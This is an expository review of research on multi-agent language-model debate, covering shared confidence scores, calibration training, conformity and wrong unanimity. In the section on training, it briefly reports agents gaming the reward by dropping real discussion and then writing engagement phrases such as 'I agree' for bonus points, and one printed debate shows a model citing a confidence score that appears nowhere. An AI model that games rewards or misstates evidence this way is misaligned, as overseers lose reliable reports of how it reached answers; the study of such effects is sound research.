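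The rule for picking the final answer explains little of the gain. In the debates without confidence, the program settled remaining disagreements at random, while in the others it took the more confident agent's answer. But with Platt-scaled token probabilities, the average accuracy of the individual agents' last answers rose by 3.2 points, almost as much as the accuracy of the pairs.

The prompt is harder to rule out as a cause. In the debates with confidence, it included an instruction to "PAY SPECIAL ATTENTION" to the scores and to re-examine any answer with a low one, while the debates without confidence had no comparable instruction. The experiments also didn't include a vote over six independent answers, the number of responses a pair produces in a debate, so these results don't show that the exchange beats a vote using the same number of responses.

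Good calibration alone did not improve debate results. Lin and Hooi also tried histogram binning, a correction that sorts answers into bins by raw confidence and replaces each answer's confidence with the share of correct answers in its bin. The resulting scores are almost perfectly calibrated on the questions used to fit the correction. Yet debates with stated confidence averaged 74.1% after this correction and 75.1% before it. Binning gives every answer in a bin the same score, which removes the differences in confidence between them. Lin and Hooi also suspect that it lowered some scores too much, including those of correct answers.

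Sharing confidence still helped when all three models debated together, but less than it did with two. One likely reason is that a pair has no majority, so only the arguments and the shared confidence can settle a disagreement. In a group of three, two agents can outvote the third.

One printed debate, about which crops people grew at the Yangshao sites in ancient China, shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a confidence score from the effect of an argument. GPT-4o-mini chose beans, millet and maize, with a confidence score of 71. Llama chose millet, cabbage and rice, with a score of 85, and explained that maize comes from the Americas and reached Asia much later. GPT-4o-mini then switched, citing both the scores and the point about maize, although the point about maize would have been a good enough reason by itself. In the last round, GPT-4o-mini also praised its peer's "high confidence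 score of 92", a score that appears nowhere else in the debate.

### Training agents to state and use confidence

Zhu and colleagues argue that correcting the confidence scores solves only half of the problem, because the agent reading them may still weigh them badly. The oracle experiment in *DebUnc* supports this. They propose training the model first to state its confidence well and then to revise its answer after reading the answers and confidence of others.

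Five agents, all copies of one model, each write out their reasoning, an answer and a whole-number confidence score from 0 (none) to 10 (complete). In the next round, each agent reads its own previous response and those of its four peers. The prompt tells it to revise if someone else's reasoning gives stronger evidence, to propose a new answer if it thinks everyone missed something, and to update its score.

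Training for the first job starts with 5,000 examples in which the target number comes from sampled confidence, so 70% would become a target of about 7. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and the training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. With *w* for the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and *z* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is proportional to

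*z* log *w* + (1 − *z*) log(1 − *w*).

The reward is never positive, and it comes closest to zero when the model has high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. The model's average reward is highest when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if it is right 60% of the time on some kind of question, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of −0.67. Stating 0.9 lowers the average to −0.98, because the penalty for being wrong at 0.9 is large.

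The formula also rewards discrimination. Suppose the model can tell which half of these questions it gets right 90% of the time and which half it gets right 30% of the time. If it states 0.9 and 0.3 for the two halves, its average reward rises to −0.47. Agent X from the earlier table, which was calibrated but always said 60%, would not get this improvement.

This training worked only on difficult questions. On easy ones, the model was right so often at a confidence of 10 that its responses all earned about the same reward, which gave it little to learn from. Zhu and colleagues therefore picked questions that the model got right about half the time. On such questions, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.58 to 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.64 to 0.76 for Llama-3.1-8B, and calibration error fell from 22 to 15 points for Qwen and from 26 to 17 for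 Llama. Sampled confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones better than either trained model's confidence did, at about 0.85, but it requires many runs per answer.

For the second job, the model reads one round of answers with their confidence, then writes its own revised answer and confidence. The reward combines 10 points for a right answer with the confidence formula, which has a weight of 3. It does not directly reward paying attention to a confident peer. The hope is that a model rewarded for being right will learn that its peers' confidence is worth using.

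At first the agents took a shortcut: they stopped discussing their peers' responses and just printed an answer. Zhu and colleagues then gave another 5 points for phrases that suggest engagement, such as "I agree" or "skeptical". This brought the discussion back, but a model can learn to write such phrases without considering its peers' responses, so the wording of these debates is poor evidence of how the agents reached their answers.

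They also changed how the debate starts. Instead of five answers, the model produces ten, and a program keeps five with as many different answers among them as possible. If the ten runs give A six times, B three times and C once, all three answers will be in the starting set, while five ordinary runs would often miss C. (Making the model's output more random didn't achieve this. At a higher setting, Qwen often gave the same answer in another language, such as Chinese or Korean.)

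With this selection, the share of questions with at least one right answer at the start rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. But Qwen's average number of different answers rose only from 1.45 to 1.61. If both Qwen results come from the same runs, about three in four of the added answers were right, a surprisingly high share.

The selection favors rare answers over frequent ones, which obscures how often each answer comes up, the information a vote uses. Zhu and colleagues prove that a diverse start improves the final result, but their proof assumes that a debate with more distinct answers is at least as likely to end on the right one. That seems plausible on hard questions, but on easy ones the most frequent answer is usually right, so the selection mostly adds wrong answers.

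### Why belief can rise on average

Zhu and colleagues change one step of Choi and colleagues' counting model. For each answer it reads, an agent adds the confidence that came with the answer, so an answer stated at 0.8 adds 0.8 instead of 1. For identical agents that all read each other, they prove that if confidence is higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones, expected belief in the right answer no longer stays level but rises from one round to the next. (The mathematical name for a quantity whose expected next value is at least its current value is a submartingale.)

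To see why, take a group of 100 agents of whom 40 have the right answer. When the 40 state a confidence of 8 on average and the other 60 state 6, the right answer receives 40 × 8 = 320 units of weight and the wrong ones receive 60 × 6 = 360. The right answer therefore has 320/680, or 47%, of the weight, although only 40% of the agents chose it. An agent's new belief is an average of its old belief, 40%, and this 47%, so it has to go up. Other confidence levels give other results:

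| Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | Weight on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 47% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 4 | 40% |
| 6 | 8 | 33% |
| 9.5 | 9 | 41% |

The group that always states 4 is perfectly calibrated, since 40% of its answers are right, but it gains nothing. The group that states 8 for right answers and 6 for wrong ones is badly overconfident, yet it gains seven points, and halving all of its numbers doesn't change that gain. Sharing confidence does harm when agents are more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. The upward drift therefore requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, and an accurate average confidence isn't enough to produce it.

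The general level of confidence can still affect the size of the drift. The last row, which has the same numbers as agent Y, has perfect discrimination, yet the weight on the right answer barely moves because 9.5 and 9 are nearly equal as weights. The drift depends on the ratio between the two averages, and overconfidence often pushes both towards the top of the scale, where the ratio is close to one. This is a good reason to stretch the scale, as Chen and colleagues did with their table of weights.

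Several rounds of debate can shift the majority from the wrong answer to the right one. Suppose each of the 100 agents starts with a count of 2 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, and states a confidence of 0.8 when right and 0.6 when wrong. If each round goes as expected, belief in the right answer rises from 40% to 47%, then to 50% and 52%. A vote on the first answers would almost certainly pick the wrong option, while a vote after three rounds would probably pick the right one.

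This view requires confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones equally well in every round, even though no agent adds new evidence. That may not hold for untrained models. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that second-round confidence closely tracked first-round confidence but barely tracked correctness.

The proof also treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages. This is an approximation that works better for large groups than for small ones, such as the five agents used in the experiments. If confidence on right answers varies widely, from very low to very high, expected belief can fall slightly even when the assumption about average confidence holds.

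*Remember and Reweight* (2026) reaches a related result in a different model of belief, where a majority's influence grows with its size. Halving the weight of the majority's answers gives a majority of four the influence of a majority of two. This helps the group when the majority is wrong but hurts it somewhat when the majority is right, so the benefit again depends on low confidence being a sign of error.

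### How much confidence adds

Zhu and colleagues tested the trained agents in five-round debates. The table gives the percentage correct on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that was not part of the training data, and the average over all six benchmarks, calculated from their scores.

| | Qwen, GPQA | Qwen, six benchmarks | Llama, GPQA | Llama, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
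| One agent | 29.8 | 71.4 | 26.6 | 65.4 |
| Majority vote | 33.5 | 74.3 | 29.0 | 68.5 |
| Plain debate | 33.9 | 70.3 | 31.6 | 66.7 |
| Plain debate, diverse start | 33.4 | 74.9 | 32.1 | 69.5 |
| Trained with confidence | 35.0 | 75.5 | 35.2 | 70.9 |
| Trained with confidence, diverse start | 36.1 | 76.0 | 35.2 | 70.8 |
| Trained without the confidence reward, diverse start | 35.3 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 70.0 |

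Debate with trained confidence beats the majority vote in every column, which plain debate doesn't do. When a diverse start is added, Qwen scores 36.1% on GPQA, compared with 33.5% for the majority vote. But those agents were also trained to revise an answer after reading several others, which could help with or without confidence.

The last row is the fairer comparison. Those agents learned to work out the best answer from their peers' responses and had a diverse start, but they weren't rewarded for good confidence. They scored 35.3%, so 1.8 of the 2.6 points gained over the vote on this benchmark didn't need the confidence reward. The remaining 0.8 points would be about four questions if the test used GPQA's full main set of 448. For Llama on GPQA, the confidence reward added 0.2 points to a gain of about six.

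Across the six benchmarks, the confidence reward added two points for Qwen and just under one for Llama. The version with the reward scored higher in 15 of 16 comparisons, counting two MMLU subjects that the paper also lists separately. So confidence probably helps, but much less than the gap between trained debate and plain debate suggests.

Even this smaller figure may be too generous. The confidence training was an extra stage, and each model's accuracy on hard questions rose by 1.1 points during it, before any debate. That gain is about as large as the effect in question, though Zhu and colleagues treat it as negligible. Qwen's training without the confidence reward also seems to have gone badly, since the trained model scored below the untrained one with the same diverse start. This makes any model compared with it look better. The paper gives no error margins for these scores.

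Another possible reason for the gains is that training improved the agents' private critique. *Learning from Self-Debate* describes this mechanism, which doesn't require agents to share confidence. The 35.3% on GPQA fits this explanation well.

The experiment also leaves out two comparisons that would help to isolate the effect of the exchange: a plain vote among the trained agents, and a vote weighted by confidence with no debate. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues have a single model answer many times, rate its confidence in each answer and take a weighted vote. They report that this finds the right answer with far fewer runs than an unweighted vote. In the example with 100 agents, a weighted vote would already give the right answer its 47% of the weight before any agent had read another's response, so only a gain beyond that is due to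 the exchange. Debate also takes more responses. Five agents produce 25 in five rounds, or 30 with the diverse start, while an ordinary vote among five agents uses five.

An example debate in the paper also supports this point. Agents were asked which phase the Moon must be in if it sets at noon. The correct answer is the third quarter, when the Moon rises around midnight. Two agents chose the waning crescent, with confidence 2 and 3, two chose the full moon, both with confidence 3, and one chose the third quarter, with confidence 2. Total confidence was 6 for the full moon, 5 for the waning crescent and 2 for the third quarter, so an agent that followed the totals would have chosen the full moon. In the next round, one of the agents that had chosen the full moon switched to the third quarter, with confidence 8, and called the reasoning of the agent that first chose it "particularly strong".

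Zhu and colleagues list several limits of their work. Their theorem reduces an agent to a counter, leaving out its reasoning, and doesn't hold if confidence still fails to correlate with correctness after training. They tested only groups of identical agents that all read each other, on English questions with a single right answer. Both models are also small and date from 2024, far from the current frontier. The experiments don't show whether a stronger model would have less to gain from the training because it already discriminates better, or would make better use of a peer's number.

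More recent work uses confidence to decide whether to hold a debate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one leading agent first answers alone. If the token probabilities in its answer are high enough, the program stops. Otherwise a peer challenges the answer and the leader revises it, and if the leader is still unsure, the program brings in another peer to help. Yoa, Sim and colleagues report about the same accuracy as full debate, using about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent.

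This avoids comparing two models' confidence scores, because the program compares the leader's confidence only with a fixed threshold. It still requires discrimination, meaning that the leader must be less confident when it is wrong. If the leader makes an error with high confidence, the error never reaches a peer that could correct it.

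## The view that exchange produces agreement rather than accuracy

Agents in a debate usually agree more at the end than at the start, but some researchers think this convergence mostly doesn't make the group more accurate. It should improve accuracy if right answers spread more easily than wrong ones. Testing whether it does requires measuring agreement separately from accuracy and comparing debate with a reflection control, in which each agent reconsiders its answer alone.

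### Accuracy before and after the exchange

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates among GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. They tested all ten possible groups of three, including groups with more than one copy of the same model. Every group answered 100 questions from each of three tests, with two rounds of debate, and repeated this five times. The table compares the groups' majority votes before and after the debate. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

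| | Commonsense questions | MMLU exam questions | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that did worse after debate | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average change, in points | −3.4 | −3.4 | +0.3 |
| Largest fall | −8.0 | −12.0 | −6.8 |
| Largest rise | none | +5.6 | +4.4 |

Many of the individual changes are within the margin of error, but all ten changes on commonsense questions are decreases, which is hard to attribute to chance even though the groups share models. Ferreira and colleagues also found that debate was weakest on this kind of question.

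A group of two copies of GPT-4o-mini and one Mistral lost accuracy on all three tests, though only by 0.4 to 2.2 points, even though most of its agents were strong. The group with one copy of each model improved the most on MMLU, from 57.8% to 63.4%, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%.

Wynn and colleagues also found that agents changed from right to wrong answers more often than from wrong to right, and that the imbalance persisted in the second round. This can happen even if wrong answers are no more persuasive, because an agent that is usually right has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. For example, an agent that is right on 75 questions out of 100, then gives up 10% of its right answers and corrects 20% of its wrong ones, loses 7.5 right answers and gains 5. Its accuracy falls even though it is twice as likely to correct an error as to give up a right answer.

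The experiment has no reflection control, so the losses could come from repeated revision and not from reading peers.

### The same agents revising alone

*The Cost of Consensus* includes this control. Ten copies of one small model answered each question and then revised twice. In the debate, each agent read the other nine agents' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In the reflection control, each agent received the same instruction to revise but saw only its own previous answer. In another condition, each agent read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether a long and distracting prompt is enough to cause harm. The group's answer was the most common of the ten final answers.

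One test used mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and the other used hard MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic. "Agreement" is the average percentage of agents that gave the group's most common answer.

| | % correct, debate | % correct, alone | % correct, unrelated reasoning | Agreement, debate | Agreement, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 83.5 | 73.0 |
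| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 67.6 | 46.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 42.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 90.1 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exam questions | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 79.6 | 64.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, exam questions | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 83.5 | 84.1 |

Debate scored below revising alone in every row, though the two differences for Llama could be due to chance. It also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Qwen's agents learned more from reasoning about something else than from their peers' work on the same question, or at least the unrelated reasoning disrupted them less.

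Qwen's results on the exam questions fit the view best, because its agents agreed more after debating and were right less often. Their stated confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the largest loss in the table, Ministral's 27.6-point drop on mathematics compared with revising alone, doesn't fit, because its agents agreed less after debating. An agent with the right answer gave it up 70% of the time, yet agents adopted the group's most common answer only 26.5% of the time. Reading nine solutions seems to have confused this model, which is a different failure from conformity.

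A length limit may have contributed. Agents could write only 350 tokens per response on the mathematics problems. In early trials on the exam questions, the same limit caused many badly formatted answers, especially from Ministral, so the experimenters raised it to 1,024 for those questions.

The published margins of error are also too narrow because they are calculated as if 100 questions asked three times were 300 separate questions. This applies to every row except Qwen on mathematics, where the model answered 1,017 problems.

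### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on wrong answers directly. They used Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, which each have roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. Three copies of one model answered separately and then debated for three rounds. The reflection control also ran for three rounds.

The 2,400 questions cover knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and whether to comply with a risky request, and 1,700 of them have a reference answer. Some of the reference answers for moral questions come from the language model that wrote the questions, and no human checked them, so "wrong" sometimes means only that the agents' answer differed from that model's.

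Debate was slightly more accurate than a vote on the first answers. Qwen went from 88.0% to 89.2%, and Gemma also gained 1.2 points. Llama's gain of 0.5 points was inconclusive, as its accuracy rose by about four points on safety questions but fell by about four on knowledge questions. These figures exclude numerical questions and any question on which the program couldn't read an agent's answer. Including the questions with unreadable answers increases debate's lead to about three points, because such answers are most common in the first round. Choi and colleagues had found the same kind of distortion.

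Wrong unanimity, the share of questions on which all agents end on the same wrong answer, was higher after debate than after reflection in all three models. It was 9.8% versus 6.6% for Qwen, 19.2% versus 11.8% for Llama, and 3.6 percentage points higher for Gemma.

When the first answers split two to one and the debate ended in full agreement, the group settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. When the initial majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups unanimously agreed on its answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama without communication.

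Unanimous wrong answers can become much more common without any change in the group's accuracy. Suppose three agents answer a question with two options, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. They then exchange answers, and any agent in the minority switches to the majority's answer.

| | Before the exchange | After the minority switches |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer is right | 78.4% | 78.4% |
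| All three agree | 37.0% | 100% |
| All three agree on the wrong answer | 2.7% | 21.6% |
| Chance that a unanimous answer is right | 92.7% | 78.4% |

The group makes the same decisions after the exchange, but its level of agreement no longer helps identify errors. Before the exchange, someone who accepted unanimous answers and checked the split ones by hand would have caught seven of the eight errors. Afterwards, they would catch none, because there would be no split answers to check.

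Batra and colleagues' results support this part of the view more strongly than the rest. They show that people should trust a unanimous answer less when the agents have read each other's responses, but not that debate makes the group's answer worse.

### How many independent voters remain

Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as a number of effective independent voters. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the agents' correctness, so that *ρ* is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Three agents then count as

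3/(1 + 2*ρ*)

independent voters. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Score each agent 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, and call the variance of one agent's score *v*. The average score of *n* independent agents has variance *v*/*n*. The average for three correlated agents has variance *v*(1 + 2*ρ*)/3, because each agent's errors partly repeat those of the other two. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *n* gives the formula. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, three agents are worth 3/2, or 1.5 independent voters.

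A longer experiment ran for twelve rounds on 600 of the questions. Where the first answers had differed, three debating agents ended up equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, depending on the model, while three agents that revised alone were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. Under the formula, these figures correspond to a correlation of 0.90 to 0.97 after debate and 0.21 to 0.38 after revising alone. By the end, 94% to 99% of the debating groups that had started out divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups that revised alone.

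Selecting questions on which the agents initially disagreed makes them look more independent than they usually are. Across all questions with a reference answer, three debating agents were equivalent to 1.07 independent voters after three rounds in every model, while three agents revising alone were equivalent to 1.27 to 1.62. So three copies of one model were far from being three independent voters even when they never communicated. Part of this correlation arises because some questions are easy for every copy and others are hard for every copy.

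A figure close to 1 can mean that the agents agreed on right answers or on wrong ones. In the example with the switching minority, the number of effective voters drops from 3 to 1 while the group's accuracy stays at 78.4%. Batra and colleagues checked whether groups agreed on right or wrong answers after twelve rounds. Among initially divided Qwen groups, 40% ended unanimously wrong after debate, against 21% after reflection, but there were only about 45 groups and the margins of error overlap.

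### Agents and people discussing the same puzzle

People who discuss a problem also move towards agreement. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared language-model groups with real human groups that had discussed the Wason card task by text chat. In a typical version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule holds? (A and 7. Many people choose the 4, but nothing on its other side could break the rule.)

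For each of 100 human groups, Shao created one agent per participant and told it to start from that participant's first answer. Without this instruction, the agents would have solved the puzzle far more often than people do, and agreed for that reason. In the main runs, every agent used the same DeepSeek model, in either its chat mode or its reasoning mode, which works through a problem at length before answering.

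Agents reached full agreement more often than people did, but the raw figures exaggerate the gap. Full agreement occurred in 24% of human groups, 86% of chat-mode groups and 96% of reasoning-mode groups. In a further check with agents running on a different model, Qwen3-14B, 66% of groups reached it. About a fifth of the human participants never wrote a message, and the scoring carried their old answers forward, so one silent person could prevent unanimity. In the 45 groups where everyone wrote a message, people reached full agreement 51.1% of the time. Agents replaying those same groups reached it 85.2% of the time in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this fairer comparison after seeing the results, though a different correction, which counted only answers people had submitted, gave almost the same gaps.

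Shao also ran the groups with their peers' messages hidden, which separates the effect of the exchange from the tendency of one model to give similar answers:

| | Agreed on the right cards | Agreed on wrong cards |
|---|---|---|
| Chat mode, messages hidden | 26.3% | 4.7% |
| Chat mode, messages visible | 55.0% | 32.0% |
| Reasoning mode, messages hidden | 91.0% | 0% |
| Reasoning mode, messages visible | 88.3% | 11.7% |

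In chat mode, the exchange doubled agreement on the right cards but multiplied agreement on wrong cards by almost seven. In reasoning mode, agents mostly found the right answer by themselves, whatever starting answer Shao had given them, and the exchange slightly reduced agreement on the right answer.

The most striking result came from a reworded puzzle that used words such as "maple" and "lantern" in place of letters and numbers. Reasoning-mode groups agreed almost every time, and 74% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer. However, Shao did not repeat this puzzle with messages hidden, so the agents may have misread the new rule in the same way without influence from their peers.

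All of this comes from one logic puzzle, and the tendency may not be general. When Shao replayed a small classroom discussion about the ethics of AI-assisted hiring, a question with no right answer, the agents stuck to their assigned opinions more than the 20 participants stuck to theirs.

### How much of the agreement is correction

Agreement would be a good outcome if it came mostly from agents correcting their errors, and in several of these experiments much of it did. Chat-mode agents in Shao's study agreed on the right cards about twice as often when they could read each other. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Qwen agents with a wrong mathematics answer corrected it 18.8% of the time after reading their peers, while those with a right answer gave it up 6.9% of the time. On exam questions the figures were 18.9% and 12.9%. So Qwen's agents improved on average as they debated, but they did no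 better than the agents that revised alone.

An agent that always copies the majority would also correct more errors than it makes, as long as majorities are usually right. A better check is whether agents join a majority more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Group Perspective Matters*, using groups of three copies of Qwen3-8B. In ordinary debate, agents with a wrong answer joined a right majority 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the test, while agents with a right answer joined a wrong majority 23% to 51% of the time. Agents that considered only how many others held each answer would have switched equally often in both cases.

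Question difficulty could explain some of this difference. Majorities tend to be right on easier questions, where a second attempt would often succeed anyway, and Wu, Song and colleagues don't compare these rates with those of agents revising alone. There are also few cases of a right agent facing a wrong majority. On grade-school mathematics, ordinary debate got only about 26 of 400 questions wrong. Even so, the results count against the idea that agents agree without regard to truth. They suggest that agents can partly tell a right majority from a wrong one but still give up right answers far too often.

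That may be why accuracy did not fall in Batra and colleagues' debates. Errors spread, but so did corrections, and the two roughly cancelled out. Accuracy could therefore rise if a debate kept the corrections and blocked some of the errors.

### Changing who reads whom

Simple changes to the debate have not achieved this. Wynn and colleagues promised agents a payoff for each right answer and told them to maximise it, but the agents gave up right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. Showing each agent fewer peers' responses didn't solve the problem either. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Qwen agents working on mathematics adopted the most common answer 69% of the time when they read responses from two peers, compared with 73% when they read nine, and debate still did no better than revising alone.

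Wu, Song and colleagues instead trained a program, called DEAR, to choose which peers' responses each agent reads, without changing the language models themselves. After every round, DEAR measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are, then selects the responses to pass to each agent and sets how random that agent's next response will be. During training, the program receives a reward when the group's final answer is right.

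One of their examples is a physics question about a Feynman diagram, a drawing physicists use to organise calculations about particles. The agents had to work out how many loops the diagram has from a size estimate that contains the factor 1/(4π)⁶. Each loop contributes 1/(4π)², so the answer is three. One agent answered three, and the other two answered six. The program gave the first agent no peers to read and passed its reasoning to the others. One of them worked out the factor for a single loop and switched to three, and the other followed a round later. In an ordinary debate, the correct agent would have read two peers who both said six.

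The table compares DEAR with other forms of debate on 400 competition mathematics problems, all with Qwen3-8B.

| Who reads what | % correct | Right agent joins a wrong majority | Wrong agent joins a right majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone | 76.3 | 51.4% | 73.9% |
| Everyone reads everyone, with varied perspectives (DMAD) | 78.8 | 70.8% | 66.4% |
| Program hides responses with improbable wording (MAD-M²) | 77.0 | 70.9% | 69.7% |
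| Program selects peers by confidence (CortexDebate) | 69.3 | 23.3% | 59.6% |
| Trained program selects peers (DEAR) | 85.0 | 18.3% | 82.5% |

DEAR both reduced harmful switching and increased helpful switching on this test and on the three others that Wu, Song and colleagues examined. Across four mathematics tests, DEAR averaged 72.3%, compared with 65.3% for ordinary debate and 65.2% for a vote among the three agents. Across four tests of general and scientific knowledge, the averages were 73.7%, 65.5% and 68.2%, respectively. A vote over sixteen answers averaged 66.6% on the mathematics tests and 66.9% on the knowledge tests, while using more tokens than DEAR. DEAR's lead over voting is larger than any that Ferreira and colleagues found for ordinary debate when both methods used the same number of answers.

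But DEAR has an advantage over the votes because it was trained on questions with known answers and can tune the randomness of each response. Wu, Song and colleagues tried to separate these effects. Accuracy fell when agents could not read their peers' responses but DEAR still tuned the randomness, so the exchange itself seemed to help. When they trained DEAR on mathematics and tested it on questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4o-mini groups scored 76.0%, compared with 72.0% in ordinary debate and 83.5% after training on general questions. So part of what DEAR learned carried over from mathematics to the other questions. Groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents also improved on mathematics, from 49.3% to 62.6%, but those tests were small and had no vote for comparison.

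The other rows of the table give reason not to treat conformity as the whole problem. Selecting peers by confidence cut harmful switching by more than half, but it gave the lowest accuracy of the five methods, and its agents also corrected fewer of their errors. The two methods with the most harmful switching both scored higher than ordinary debate. Wu, Song and colleagues argue that filtering by confidence can increase blind conformity, because models are often confident when they are wrong. In their own measurements, however, the confidence-based method reduced harmful switching on all four tests. Its weakness on these problems was the missed corrections, which would be expected if the confidence values did not reliably show which peer was right.

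## Does a model's confidence show which of two models is right?

When two agents disagree, comparing their confidence helps only if the more confident one is usually right. This may not be the case even if each agent is perfectly calibrated.

Suppose agents A and B answer the same 100 questions, 50 easy and 50 hard. Each gets 90% of the easy questions and half of the hard ones right, and states 90% confidence on every easy question and 50% on every hard one. Both are perfectly calibrated, and their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.74. But they state the same confidence as each other on every question, so when they disagree, their confidence doesn't show which is right.

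If each agent's figures stay the same but the questions that are easy for B are unrelated to those that are easy for A, A will sometimes state 90% where B states 50%. On those questions, if the two err independently, A alone is right 45% of the time and B alone 5%. So when only one of them is right, it is the more confident one nine times out of ten.

In the first case, both agents recognise questions that are hard for everyone. In the second, each has some information about its own strengths. A study that measures one model at a time would get identical results in both cases, so most calibration research can't show whether agents would gain from comparing their confidence.

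### Debates that both sides expect to win

In a debate with one winner, the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%, so accurate estimates should average 50%. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) used this fact to check the confidence of ten models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The models held 60 debates on six policy questions, each arguing an assigned side. Each side wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each speech privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Neither side saw its opponent's opening speech before giving its first rating. In three further sets of 60 debates, each model faced a copy of itself.

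| | Average after opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Debates where both sides ended at 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Own copy | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Own copy, each side sees the other's ratings | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3% |
| Own copy, prompt gives the chance as exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |

When two copies of one model debated each other, their average confidence of winning rose by 11 points as they exchanged arguments, although they couldn't both be favourites. It rose by 7 points even when the prompt gave the correct figure of 50%. The average should be 50% despite the AI judges awarding about 70% of the debates to the side opposing the motion, because any advantage for one side is an equal disadvantage for the other.

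The third row matters most for exchanging confidence. A model that could see that its opponent also expected to win didn't become noticeably less confident. What did help was a prompt asking each model to consider how its opponent could win, which limited the rise to 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. (People have the same problem. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average, though their individual estimates varied much more than the models' did.)

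These debates show that the models were overconfident, but their confidence could still have predicted the winner. If every model overestimated its chance of winning by 25 points, the side with the better chance would still report the higher number. Checking this requires knowing who won, but the AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The models were also assigned sides to argue, whereas agents answering an exam question defend their own answers.

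Confidence also rises when the questions have right answers. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), the reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 debated questions about cause and effect. Neither ever stated confidence below 60%, and both became much more confident in the answer they finally agreed on. A model that kept its answer after hearing objections lost no confidence. Some of the rise may be justified, because agreement between two different models is some evidence that they are right.

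### Asking twenty models what they can answer

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether differences in confidence between models match differences in performance. They used 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and six benchmarks. One was SQuAD, a reading test that they turned into a general-knowledge test by removing the passages containing the answers. The others covered exam questions, legal reasoning, scientific programming and mathematics (MATH and the olympiad-level OmniMath). They asked each model to say yes or no to whether it could solve a question before attempting it, and separately recorded whether it did.

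Their measure, pairwise calibration, compares two models at a time. For each question, the confidence score is +1 if only the first model outputs that it can answer, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. The performance score is +1 if only the first model gets the question right, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. Pairwise calibration is the rank correlation (Kendall's τ-b, from −1 to 1) between these two lists of scores. It is positive if the more confident model tends to be the one that gets the question right.

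Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions:

| | Only A is right | Both or neither right | Only B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A says it can answer | 55 | 100 | 45 |
| Both say the same | 150 | 300 | 150 |
| Only B says it can answer | 45 | 100 | 55 |

On 200 of these questions, one model claims it can answer, the other doesn't, and exactly one answers correctly. The model that made the claim is right on 110 of them, or 55%, and the pairwise calibration is 0.04. If that model were right on 180, the pairwise calibration would be 0.32.

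Across all pairs of real models, Moran and Whiting found averages of 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on OmniMath. Both are too large to be due to chance, but at these values, and with splits like those in the table, following the more confident model is only slightly better than choosing between the two at random.

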